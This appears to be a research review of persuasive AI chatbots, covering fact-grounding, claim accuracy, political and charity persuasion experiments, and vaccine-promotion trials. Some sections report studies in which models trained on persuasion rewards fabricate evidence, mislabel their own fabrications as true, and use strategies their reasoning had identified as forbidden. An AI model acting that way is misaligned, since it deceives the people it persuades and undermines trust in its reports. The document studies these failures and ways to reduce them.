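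The conversations with people also revealed a problem that had not appeared with simulated users. Simulated users talked freely about their thoughts and feelings, which provided material for searches. Some real participants simply wrote that they would not donate. PersuaBot and WikiChat then repeated themselves, although both are designed to avoid reusing facts. Furumai and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should eventually accept a refusal and end the conversation politely. This would also remove the situation in which a model is most likely to run out of evidence while still under instructions to continue.

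### How many conversations contain a made-up claim?

A support rate of 94.3% means that about one claim in eighteen lacks support, but the persuadee hears a whole conversation. The 160 people heard about three claims each. If errors are independent, the chance that a conversation with PersuaBot contained at least one unsupported claim is therefore 1 − 0.943³, or about 16%. The simulated conversations with GPT-3.5 averaged nearly nine claims, and a chatbot that packs its messages with facts could reach 22. Applying the support rates from the test with real people to conversations of these lengths gives:

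| System | 3 claims | 9 claims | 22 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersuaBot | 16% | 41% | 73% |
| WikiChat | 30% | 66% | 93% |
| RAP-based | 49% | 87% | 99% |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 56% | 91% | over 99% |

The benefit of retrieval can disappear if the chatbot then makes many more claims. At PersuaBot's support rate, a conversation with 22 claims contains 1.25 unsupported ones on average, whereas a three-claim conversation with GPT-3.5 alone contains 0.72. To keep the risk of at least one unsupported claim at 16% over 22 claims, a chatbot would need a support rate of about 99.2%.

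These averages do not depend on whether the errors are independent, but the percentages in the table do. If errors cluster in a few conversations, fewer people hear one, but those people hear several. There is reason to expect some clustering, because a model's earlier replies are part of the input for its next one. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn reappeared later.

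They also found that the hallucination rate rose in later turns on the tasks that required citations, so measurements from short conversations may underestimate the rate in long ones. A persuader that checks only its newest draft could miss this problem, since old errors remain in the conversation that the model reads. It would help to remove a claim from that history if a later check shows it is unsupported, and to tell the user about the correction.

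### Training a model to win

Developers told these chatbots to persuade but did not train them on whether they succeeded. Such an instruction need not produce many outright falsehoods. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes models instructed to promote sponsored books in their recommendations. They fabricated claims only 3 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others. They relied mainly on tone, using superlatives and emotional language 96 points more often for sponsored books and adding caveats 55 points more often for the others.

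A company could also train a model on the messages that work best. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether this makes a model less faithful to the facts it is given. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They told the models to stay truthful to the source text, which served as the retrieved passage.

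For each text, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated readers, played by GPT-4o mini, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the comments that the readers had made. Afterwards, GPT-4o compared new messages with the supplied texts and flagged those that misrepresented them. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged:

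| What GPT-4o looked for | Model | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Also trained on comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
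| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Some of the errors are small. A news article reported that a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta had killed at least 78 people, but a trained model's output gave the figure as 80. Another model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

El and Zou summarise their results as relative increases, which make some of the changes look bigger than they are. Their 14% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in every thousand. GPT-4o checked each set of messages three times, and in two of those rounds it flagged 2.54% both before and after training. The increase for Qwen's social media posts is much more convincing, since the rate nearly tripled, but Llama's posts became more accurate.

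The researchers repeated the experiment with simulated readers described by age, income and similar details instead of a life story. Misrepresentation in sales pitches rose again, by a relative 18% on average. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and in social media posts it rose in only one of the four trained models. Training for approval can make a model less faithful to its source, but in this experiment the effect depended on the model, the task and the audience.

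A later experiment, which is not a direct replication, found a much larger effect in conversations. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used records of criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played a juror and stated, after each of three turns, how likely it was to convict. The researchers rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for the change in that probability:

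reward = *μ₃* − *μ₀* + 0.1·*f*

Here *μ₀* is the juror's probability of convicting at the start, *μ₃* is the probability after the third turn, and *f* is a small bonus for writing in the right format. With a stubborn juror who started at 0.1, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 raised the probability by 0.49 at first and by 0.86, almost to certainty, after 100 steps of training. Over the same 100 steps, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

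One of the trials concerns a killing in Hammersmith in 1804, after weeks of rumours about a ghost. One fabricated claim was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing, which the evidence does not establish. The trained prosecutor fabricated evidence in 73% of trials with a neutral juror, who started at 0.5, and in nearly all trials with a stubborn one. Resistance seems to have encouraged fabrication, as Furumai and colleagues suspected it did with their tough users, though here the model had learned to fabricate through training.

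The model also made up facts in tasks it was not trained on, where it had to persuade a buyer to view a house or a patient to eat better. Logical appeals were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward did not distinguish between arguments based on the evidence and invented facts.

### Knowing that a claim is false

A model that makes up evidence can fail to identify it as unsupported when asked. Wei and colleagues showed the prosecutor models some of the fabricated claims and asked whether each was a true fact about the case. As training went on, the models wrongly labelled more of them as true. They also made more mistakes when the question came in the middle of the trial than when it came on its own.

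Wei and colleagues trained models to spot unsupported claims. The models became almost perfect at it but kept using about as many misleading or coercive strategies as before. Explaining in the prompt which strategies were unacceptable helped at first, but the benefit faded as training for success continued. In some cases, the model's reasoning showed that it had identified a strategy as forbidden before using it anyway.

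Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each kind of misleading or coercive strategy that a checking model found in the conversation. Leaving aside the format bonus, a prosecutor that uses two kinds of these strategies to move a stubborn juror from 0.1 to 0.9 earns 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2. An honest argument that moves the juror only to 0.5 earns 0.4, so training now favours honesty.

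After 200 steps with this penalty, the number of such strategies per trial fell by 55 to 57%, but persuasion also improved less. The change in the juror's belief grew by only about a quarter during training. Without the penalty, it had grown by three quarters in one model and more than doubled in the other, though the starting prompts were different. Starting from honest examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4 mini, improved both results.

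The penalty reduced coercion, such as urging the juror to change its mind, more than it reduced distortion of the evidence. This may be partly because it counts all false information as a single strategy, so a prosecutor that has made up one piece of evidence receives no further penalty for making up five more. Penalizing each unsupported claim would remove that loophole, but it would require a checker that can reliably find every one.

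## Do facts persuade, and do they have to be true?

Retrieval gives a persuasive chatbot facts to use and usually reduces how many it invents. Whether this makes the chatbot more persuasive depends on how much facts persuade people, and on whether false claims would work just as well. PersuaBot's ratings can't settle either question, because they came from small groups of people who were judging a chatbot, not reporting changes in their own views. Much larger experiments have since measured changes in opinions, voting preferences and donations, although they were not designed to test retrieval.

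### Eight ways to argue about politics

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), whose claim-checking method Rauchfleisch and Jungherr later adopted. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. The persuasive effect is how much their average agreement afterwards differed from that of a control group that no model had tried to persuade.

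The model received one of eight prompts, chosen at random. With the basic prompt, its only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. With the information prompt, it was instructed to use plenty of facts and evidence. Other prompts instructed it to tell personal stories, appeal to the user's own moral values (moral reframing), or listen at length before making any argument (deep canvassing).

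The basic prompt moved people by 8.34 points and the information prompt by 10.60, or 27% more. None of the other six prompts beat the basic one by more than 1.37 points, and moral reframing and deep canvassing were significantly less persuasive than the basic prompt.

The information prompt also produced the highest claim density. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim per conversation was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion, so a prompt that added ten claims would be expected to add about three points. Because the prompts were assigned at random, something about them caused the differences in persuasion, but it may not have been the number of claims. A model told to give evidence may also argue more clearly or stay closer to the subject.

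### Taking the facts away

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested what facts contribute by removing them from some conversations. Americans who believed a conspiracy theory described it and their reasons for believing it, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and then talked to GPT-4. In the standard version, the model answered those reasons with evidence. In the "No Facts" version, it still said that the theory was false, but its instructions prohibited evidence, counterarguments and reasoning.

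In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Their models argued for one of two leading candidates, and some were told to avoid facts and evidence.

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | With facts | Without facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories, US | Fall in belief | 10.9 | 3.8 |
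| Federal election, Canada | Gap in candidate preference | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Presidential election, Poland | Gap in candidate preference | 9.9 | 2.2 |

All three scales run from 0 to 100. The election figures are the gap between people whose chatbot supported one candidate and people whose chatbot supported the other, so they combine movement in both directions. Without facts, the effect shrank by 59% to 78%. In Poland, removing personalisation from the chatbot's arguments made no significant difference.

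Even the 3.8 points may overstate how much the chatbot persuaded people without facts. In a second experiment by Costello and colleagues, people who had talked about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs, also became less confident in their theory, by 1.4 points.

When the model could not use evidence, it instead told stories, drew analogies, and in 91% of its first messages asked people to think about those affected by the events in question, such as the victims of the 9/11 attacks. GPT-4o rated these conversations as having as much rapport-building as those with the standard version and far more storytelling. They contained about 0.7 specific factual claims each, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

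These experiments show that an evidence-based argument persuades much better than an argument without evidence. They don't show how much of the difference comes from the kind of fact a search would find, because the instructions removed facts, sources and reasoning together. Costello and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A conspiracy believer might be persuaded by a fact that needs looking up, such as the temperature at which steel weakens, or by reasoning alone, such as the point that thousands of people would have had to keep a secret for 50 years.

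### Slowing the AI down

If facts persuade, a chatbot has an advantage over people because it can produce so many. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues compared models given the information prompt with several groups of human persuaders. The most persuasive were 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, and the researchers paid them to prepare for about eight hours. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more.

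Forty-three of the debaters then returned for coaching. They practised against the AI, read its prompt, and could see what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. After the coaching, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

One difference that coaching could not remove was speed. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The researchers therefore tested a version of the AI that had to match the debaters in both respects. Delaying the replies was easy, but models follow word limits only loosely, so each day the researchers reset the length they asked for:

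ℓ = (*E* − *p*·*M*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the debaters' average message length, *M* is the model's average so far, *p* is the share of the planned conversations already finished, and ℓ is the new target length. Suppose the debaters average 51 words and the model has averaged 57 halfway through. The target for the second half is (51 − 0.5 × 57) / 0.5, or 45 words, which would bring the model's overall average back to 51.

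The constrained AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37. It was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained AI and tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7). Its conversations had just as many turns, so people leaving early does not explain the drop in persuasiveness.

This points to volume as the explanation, because the underlying models had the same knowledge and reasoning ability as before but less room to use them. People's ratings of the conversation fit this explanation. On 100-point scales, the constraint lowered ratings of argument strength and of how much people felt they had learned by about 12 points each, and ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood by 6 to 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

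But the constraint also removed explanation, examples and everything else that takes up words, and it added long waits. When the researchers put the number of claims and the number of words into the same statistical model, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion, but the two are so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate.

The debaters' results are a reason for caution. Coaching raised their claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies about three claims before coaching and four or five after it. At human speed, the coached debaters were as persuasive as an AI that made 12, so something other than the number of claims must have made their writing persuasive.

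### The right fact or many facts?

Each additional claim also seems to add less than the one before. The unconstrained AI made about 25 more claims than the constrained one and gained 4.2 more points, or 0.17 points per extra claim, compared with 0.30 in the 2025 study. The gain may be better described as roughly constant for each doubling of the number of claims, at about 2.6 points here.

That helps explain why shorter replies reduced belief in conspiracy theories at least as much as longer ones in one experiment, despite the importance of volume. Costello and colleagues told one version of their chatbot to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. It wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2. Belief fell by 13.8 points.

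If each doubling of the number of claims adds 2.6 points, losing a third of the claims should reduce the effect by only about 1.5 points. The experiment was too small to detect a loss of that size, since the shorter version could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 points better. The two studies are therefore compatible, even if the number of claims matters for conspiracy theories as it does for politics.

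But Costello and colleagues suggest that persuasion depends on the right piece of counterevidence, not the number of pieces. A persuader who makes 37 claims is more likely to include that piece by chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also consider this explanation, along with the possibility that people take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one.

If people are persuaded by the one fact that answers their doubt, a retrieval system that finds it could present far fewer facts, which would give the chatbot fewer chances to be wrong. If they are persuaded by the number of facts, the system has to keep finding new ones. The early chatbot on eating less meat favours the first view, since it did much better when its arguments matched the user's concern, with the number of arguments fixed at twelve. No experiment has yet varied the relevance and the number of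 retrieved facts separately.

### More claims, more errors

The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues is best known for finding that the models were less accurate when they used more facts. With most prompts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made fewer than 10 claims per conversation, and 78% of them were accurate. With the information prompt, it made more than 25, and 62% were accurate. If the counts were exactly 10 and 25, a persuadee would hear about twice as many accurate claims with the information prompt, but more than four times as many inaccurate ones (9.5 instead of 2.2).

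The study describes web search only for the model that checked the 466,769 claims. The persuading models apparently relied on their training alone to write those claims. This probably explains part of the decline, because a model that must produce 25 facts about one policy will soon reach ones it is less likely to get right.

The researchers also optimised some models for persuasion. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the user's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. They also used supervised fine-tuning to train the persuading model to imitate about 9,000 persuasive conversations.

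| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating successful conversations (Llama models) | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

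In these results, persuasion often rises as accuracy falls, but the size of the trade-off varies. The reward model raised persuasion by 2.32 points with little loss of accuracy, while the newer GPT-4o lost a great deal of accuracy for a gain not much larger. Imitation made the Llama models more accurate without making them less persuasive.

The reward model's gain is also too large for claim density alone to explain. The model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 points. Most of the improvement must have come from what the chosen replies said or how they said it.

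Conversations that combined the most effective model, prompt and training moved people by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. These conversations averaged 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, so a typical person heard six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

All these models are now old, and using many facts does not seem to inevitably reduce accuracy. The fact-based chatbot that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested in 2026 made far more claims per message than these models did on average, yet a much smaller share of its claims failed the same kind of check.

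### Did the false claims do the persuading?

The most persuasive models were less accurate, and there are two possible explanations. Falsehoods may persuade better than facts, since someone who makes up evidence can make it as striking as they like. Or the models may have persuaded people by making many claims, which also led them to make more mistakes.

In a test of this, shown in the last row of the table, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, and it was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary information prompt. They also compared all the conditions while holding the total number of claims constant, and found no sign that a larger number of inaccurate claims went with more persuasion. Both results suggest that the errors were a by-product.

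The fabrication test is weaker than it sounds, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. At ten claims per conversation, that is one extra false claim in every four conversations, which could hardly have changed many minds whatever its effect. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* says that AIs "are equally persuasive when they're telling the truth or lying", which is a firmer statement than this test can support.

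The experiments with debaters provide better evidence. The number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups, while the number of all claims explained 89%. If false claims had no influence, the number of accurate claims should have explained at least as much of the variation. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about equally strong links to persuasion, so false claims probably persuade people about as well as true ones.

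People did not notice inaccurate claims either. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people thought their partner had "lied or made things up" (0.05). Furumai and colleagues warn that users lose trust in a persuader that invents facts, but that applies only to users who notice, and in a ten-minute chat hardly anyone seems to.

The election experiments hint at the same conclusion. Lin and colleagues report that in all three countries, the models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting their opponents. Political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), point out that this happened even though the models were instructed to be truthful. They attribute it to imbalances in the models' knowledge.

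AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that in the United States, the model for Donald Trump moved likely voters for Kamala Harris by 1.5 points, and the model for Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9. The Trump model was less accurate, so its errors gave it no visible advantage. But the two groups of voters differ in too many ways for this to be a fair test of how accuracy affects persuasion.

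### What this implies for grounding

If true and false claims persuade about equally well, a system that replaces each false claim with a supported one should be no less persuasive, but one that only deletes false claims should lose some of its effect. In the GPT-4o conversation with 25 claims, 62% were accurate. At 0.30 points per claim, deleting the other 9.5 would reduce an effect of about ten points by almost three. The ratings of PersuaBot, which replaces false claims, and WikiChat, which deletes them, are consistent with this.

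This is a prediction from indirect evidence. None of these experiments compared how far opinions moved in a group given a model with retrieval and a group given the same model without it, with the number of claims kept equal. Retrieval could change more than accuracy. If the corpus has fewer than 25 relevant facts, a grounded chatbot has to make a shorter argument. A real case may also be duller than an invented one, for example if the charity's website has no story as fitting as Maria's. But a source that users can open might persuade those who doubt a bare claim.

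The same evidence gives a persuader little reason to check facts just to be more persuasive. More facts help, and a search engine is a good way to find them, but people also respond to unchecked claims. Any pressure to be accurate has to come from something other than the persuadee's reaction in the chat.

### Raising money for Save the Children

Most of these studies measured opinions, but the last experiment with human persuaders by Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations. They worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to one of 18 AppcoUK canvassers, to Claude Opus 4.6, or, in the control group, to an AI about a neutral topic. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

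The canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than the control conversation, and the AI raised 21.3 pence more, over three times the canvassers' increase. The proportion of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated about 13 pence more on average.

Claude was instructed to share concrete facts about how individual donations produce measurable results. Hackenburg and colleagues don't describe giving it a fact sheet or a collection of charity pages, so the facts seem to have come from the model's training. They ran their automatic fact-check on the persuaders' messages in every experiment, but they don't report a separate accuracy figure for the donation conversations in their main text. It is therefore unclear whether people donated because of accurate facts.

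The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the facts, because no group talked to Claude without them. People rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about, but its biggest lead was in helping them plan how to give, not in telling them what a donation achieves. The canvassers also had to type every message and could not paste prepared text, which is a handicap for people who normally fundraise by talking.

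There is a further reason to doubt that facts alone explain the donations. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The prompt that asked for facts about the issue was among the best at increasing support for a petition, but the worst of eight at getting people to sign it:

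| What the chatbot's prompt asked for | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A free choice from all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Planning when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Building up from small commitments | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The other four prompts had effects of between 16.2 and 20.6 points. They included an emotional prompt and the one Claude later used for Save the Children, which was about the impact of individual actions. Across all eight prompts, a prompt's effect on people's support for a petition barely predicted its effect on whether they signed.

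The researchers sensibly explain that the conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but produced signatures mainly among people who already did. A supporter doesn't need to learn why nuclear weapons are dangerous, and may need only a nudge to sign. Many people a children's charity approaches are in the same position, since few object to helping children. More facts about poverty may do little to persuade them, though facts about what a pound can do might still remove a doubt.

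Facts may still be useful for fundraising. Even the least effective prompt raised signing by 16 percentage points, and the gaps between strategies were small compared with the effect of having the conversation at all. A signature and part of a £1 bonus are also small things to give. When the researchers offered the donation participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave. The effect on opinions lasted a little better, with 1.9 of the AI's original 12.9 points remaining after five to ten months.

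### What is left for social content

RAP and PersuaBot were designed on the assumption that a persuader has to combine facts with warmth. In the experiments on opinions, social content mattered much less than facts. Costello and colleagues told one version of their chatbot to inform people and not to persuade them. It used about as much evidence as the standard version but did far less to build rapport, and belief fell by 11.6 points, compared with 10.9 for the standard version. Their No Facts version built plenty of rapport but used hardly any evidence, and it reduced belief much less.

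Belief fell more in conversations that contained more evidence and cited experts more often. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy were not reliably linked to how far it fell. The same seems to be true of human persuaders. In 71% of the human conversations in the debaters study and its sequels, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. RAP's social replies did not clearly raise its persuasiveness ratings either.

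But these studies tested extra warmth in chatbots that were already polite, and none used a rude one. AIhub reports that politeness and giving evidence were the models' most common tactics in the election experiments, and current models are courteous even when nobody asks them to be. The conspiracy experiments could also reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points between versions, so they would probably have missed a benefit of two or three points from rapport.

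The same caution applies to stories. A language model prompted to tell a story without a corpus can only invent one or retell a famous one, so such a prompt tests storytelling without retrieval. PersuaBot's account of Maha and Maya is both a story and a set of checkable claims, but none of these experiments compared a real, documented story with a list of statistics.

Social content may also matter more for action than for opinion. In the petition experiments, the prompt that let the model mix emotional appeals, planning and facts beat the prompt for facts alone by 7.5 percentage points. Conversations also persuaded people more than single messages did. In the 2025 political study, talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and with GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. Costello and colleagues found a smaller difference, estimating that a single message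 tailored to the person's belief had 79% of the effect of a full conversation. A conversation lets the persuader respond to what people say, but it also has room for many more facts than a single message, and these comparisons don't separate the two effects.

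## What have trials with health topics shown?

Builders of persuasive chatbots can find specialist-reviewed evidence more easily for health than for politics or charity. Health agencies publish guidance on most of the questions that a vaccine chatbot will hear, and its builder can use that guidance as a starting corpus. But mistakes about health are also more dangerous. For example, Hong Kong recommends a yearly flu vaccine for everyone aged 65 or over, but a person who had a severe allergic reaction to an earlier dose should not simply follow that advice.

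People who hesitate often have a specific worry, too. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), two experts sorted 16,950 questions that Chinese parents had asked a chatbot about vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancer. Of the 1,051 parents who used the chatbot, 931 (89%) asked about safety or side effects.

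### Choosing questions about COVID-19 vaccines

One of the earlier trials used a chatbot with no language model. *Information delivered by a chatbot has a positive impact on COVID-19 vaccines* (Altay, Hacquin and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 701 people in France, who picked questions from a menu. The researchers had prepared the answers from scientific sources, and vaccine specialists had approved them, according to CNRS's *Chatbot for addressing COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*. After users spent a few minutes with the chatbot, the share who did not intend to get vaccinated fell from 36% to 29%.

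The comparison group read 90 words from a government website. The chatbot's users received much more information, spent longer on it, and could ask why they should trust it. Any of these differences might explain why they changed their minds more.

In *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines*, Brand and Stafford (2022) held these factors constant. They turned the French material into 20 written dialogues of 200 to 500 words and recruited 716 British adults who had earlier described themselves as against COVID-19 vaccines or neutral. Everyone read four dialogues. One group chose which questions to read about, and the other received a random selection.

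Refusal fell from 54% to 47% among people who chose and from 53% to 42% among those who did not, so choosing brought no detectable benefit. However, there was no comparison group without the dialogues, and part of the fall in both groups may come from people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

This seems to conflict with the results for the chatbot about eating less meat, which did much better when its arguments matched the user's concern. But Brand and Stafford's random selection covered four of five broad worries, such as whether the vaccine was safe and whether its makers had rushed it, so most readers probably saw something about their own worry without choosing it.

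### Chatbots compared with leaflets

The computer scientist Sharath Chandra Guntuku argues in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* that "comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test", because health agencies already have leaflets. He is the senior author of a trial that compared a chatbot with such leaflets, *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025). The trial recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose child had not had the HPV vaccine, or who weren't sure whether their child had.

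One group of parents received no message, and another read 589 to 680 words of official material from their own country. Two more groups talked to GPT-4o, which was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. It replied in its usual style to one group and used at most three sentences per message with the other. Reading and talking both lasted at least three minutes.

Parents rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to vaccinate the child within a year. The table shows how much higher the ratings were than in the group that received no message:

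| | Straight afterwards | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official leaflet | 13.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 12.1 | 3.3 (not significant) | 3.7 (not significant) |
| Chatbot, short messages | 8.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 (not significant) |

All three effects shrank by more than half within 15 days. After 45 days, only the leaflet's effect was still significant, so Sehgal and colleagues conclude that it lasted longer. That conclusion is uncertain because the usual-style chatbot's effect only just missed significance (*p* = 0.053). In a direct comparison after 45 days, the chatbot's effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 6 points worse than the leaflet's to 2 points better. More parents also gave up partway through in the chatbot groups (39 and 33, against 9 with the leaflet).

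A larger trial, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent*, had a similar result. In October 2025, it recruited 7,368 Americans who had unvaccinated children or no children yet. Compared with a chat about another topic, talking to GPT-4 Turbo raised the intention to vaccinate a son by 9.7 points and a daughter by 7.7. A CDC brochure raised it by 8.0 points for a son and 5.5 for a daughter. The conversation's effects were slightly higher than the brochure's, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

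So a short conversation seems to add little, on average, to a good leaflet. Yet in the experiment on Charlie Kirk's death, talking to a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories more than reading a list of facts did. This may be because parents' worries about a vaccine are fairly predictable, so a leaflet can address most of them, while people who believe a conspiracy theory have reasons that the writer of a fact sheet may not anticipate.

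If that is right, conversation should help most when a parent has an unusual worry. There is a hint of this in the larger trial, where the model produced jumps of more than 30 points significantly more often than the brochure did. But the researchers ran this analysis after the fact, and a large jump does not show that the parent's worry was unusual.

Parents found the usual-style chatbot more empathetic than the leaflet, but it persuaded them no better. Among the chatbot conversations, those with more evidence and more mentions of trusted experts tended to be followed by higher intention, and those with more personalised empathy by lower intention. A chatbot may offer more empathy to parents who are already resisting, so this correlation doesn't show that empathy put them off.

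Neither trial describes giving its chatbot a corpus, yet checks found few errors. In the larger trial, an AI checker with web search judged about 60 of 15,559 claims (0.4%) to be medically inaccurate. In the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, a clinician reviewed 50 evidence-rich replies and judged all of them accurate and appropriate. Fifty is a small sample, though. Even if one such reply in 17 contained an error, a sample of 50 would have about a 5% chance of containing none (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05).

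Because HPV vaccination is so well documented, retrieval is likely to help most with local details a model may not know, such as which clinic has the vaccine and what it costs.

### From intention to vaccination

None of the approaches in the trial by Sehgal and colleagues significantly raised the number of children who got the vaccine within 45 days. Only 82 parents reported a vaccination by then, so the trial could have missed even a doubling in vaccinations. People's intentions also seem easier to change when the act itself is easy. Sehgal and colleagues cite their earlier trial, *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), in which a chatbot made people more willing to do a stool test but no more willing to have a colonoscopy.

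Hou and colleagues measured what parents did. They ran a cluster trial, randomly assigning 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province instead of individual parents. For two weeks, parents in half of the classes could use a chatbot in which GPT-4 retrieved material from a database. Public health experts had verified every item in the database, which drew only on Chinese health authorities and covered common rumours as well as prices, locations and booking. The other parents received the usual local promotion of the vaccine.

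| After two weeks | Chatbot (1,294 parents) | Usual promotion (1,377 parents) |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated | 17 (1.3%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Appointment booked | 75 (5.8%) | 24 (1.7%) |
| Consulted a health professional about it | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Willing to vaccinate (before the trial) | 70.9% (74.3%) | 68.1% (72.1%) |

The main result, 7.1% versus 1.8%, combines the first two rows. Most of the difference comes from appointments, which parents reported themselves, while the researchers verified vaccinations against official records. The researchers had good reason to count appointments, because families paid for the vaccine themselves and the version most of them wanted often had a waiting list of half a year or more.

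The chatbot had no detectable effect on willingness. Almost three-quarters of the parents were willing before they used it, so it may have worked mainly by helping them act. Similarly, in the petition experiments, conversations produced signatures mostly from people who already supported the cause.

Parents in the chatbot group also received a link to the chatbot every four days, while the comparison group received no reminders. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that these reminders may have kept the vaccine on parents' minds. The trial shows that the chatbot and reminders were effective in combination, but not how much the chatbot's answers contributed.

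*A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of conversation by giving both groups a chatbot. The trial randomly assigned 374 people aged 65 or over who had never had the pneumococcal vaccine, which is free for that age group in Hong Kong, where the trial took place. Once a month for four months, the chatbot sent the comparison group a three-minute video in which a doctor explained the risks of the disease and the benefits of the vaccine.

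The other group's chatbot first asked whether the person intended to get the vaccine. People who did not intend to get it saw a video about the danger of the disease, while those who intended to get it at some point saw one about the vaccine's safety, in which older people described their mild side effects. Those planning to get it within a month received details of nearby hospitals and chose a time and place. This chatbot also answered questions immediately by matching keywords to a database, whereas the comparison group had to wait for staff to reply.

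A year after the sessions ended, 55 of the 187 people in the tailored group had received the vaccine (29.4%), compared with 35 of 187 in the other group (18.7%). All 90 sent in a receipt. This is the best evidence from these trials that interaction helps when the key facts are much the same. The result also measures actual vaccinations rather than intentions, which can fade after 45 days.

The tailored chatbot's added benefit may have had little to do with argument. Only 70 people in the tailored group asked a question, and the help with choosing a hospital and a time could have mattered more. Also, 80% of the tailored group completed at least one session, compared with 58% of the comparison group, so more people saw the facts.

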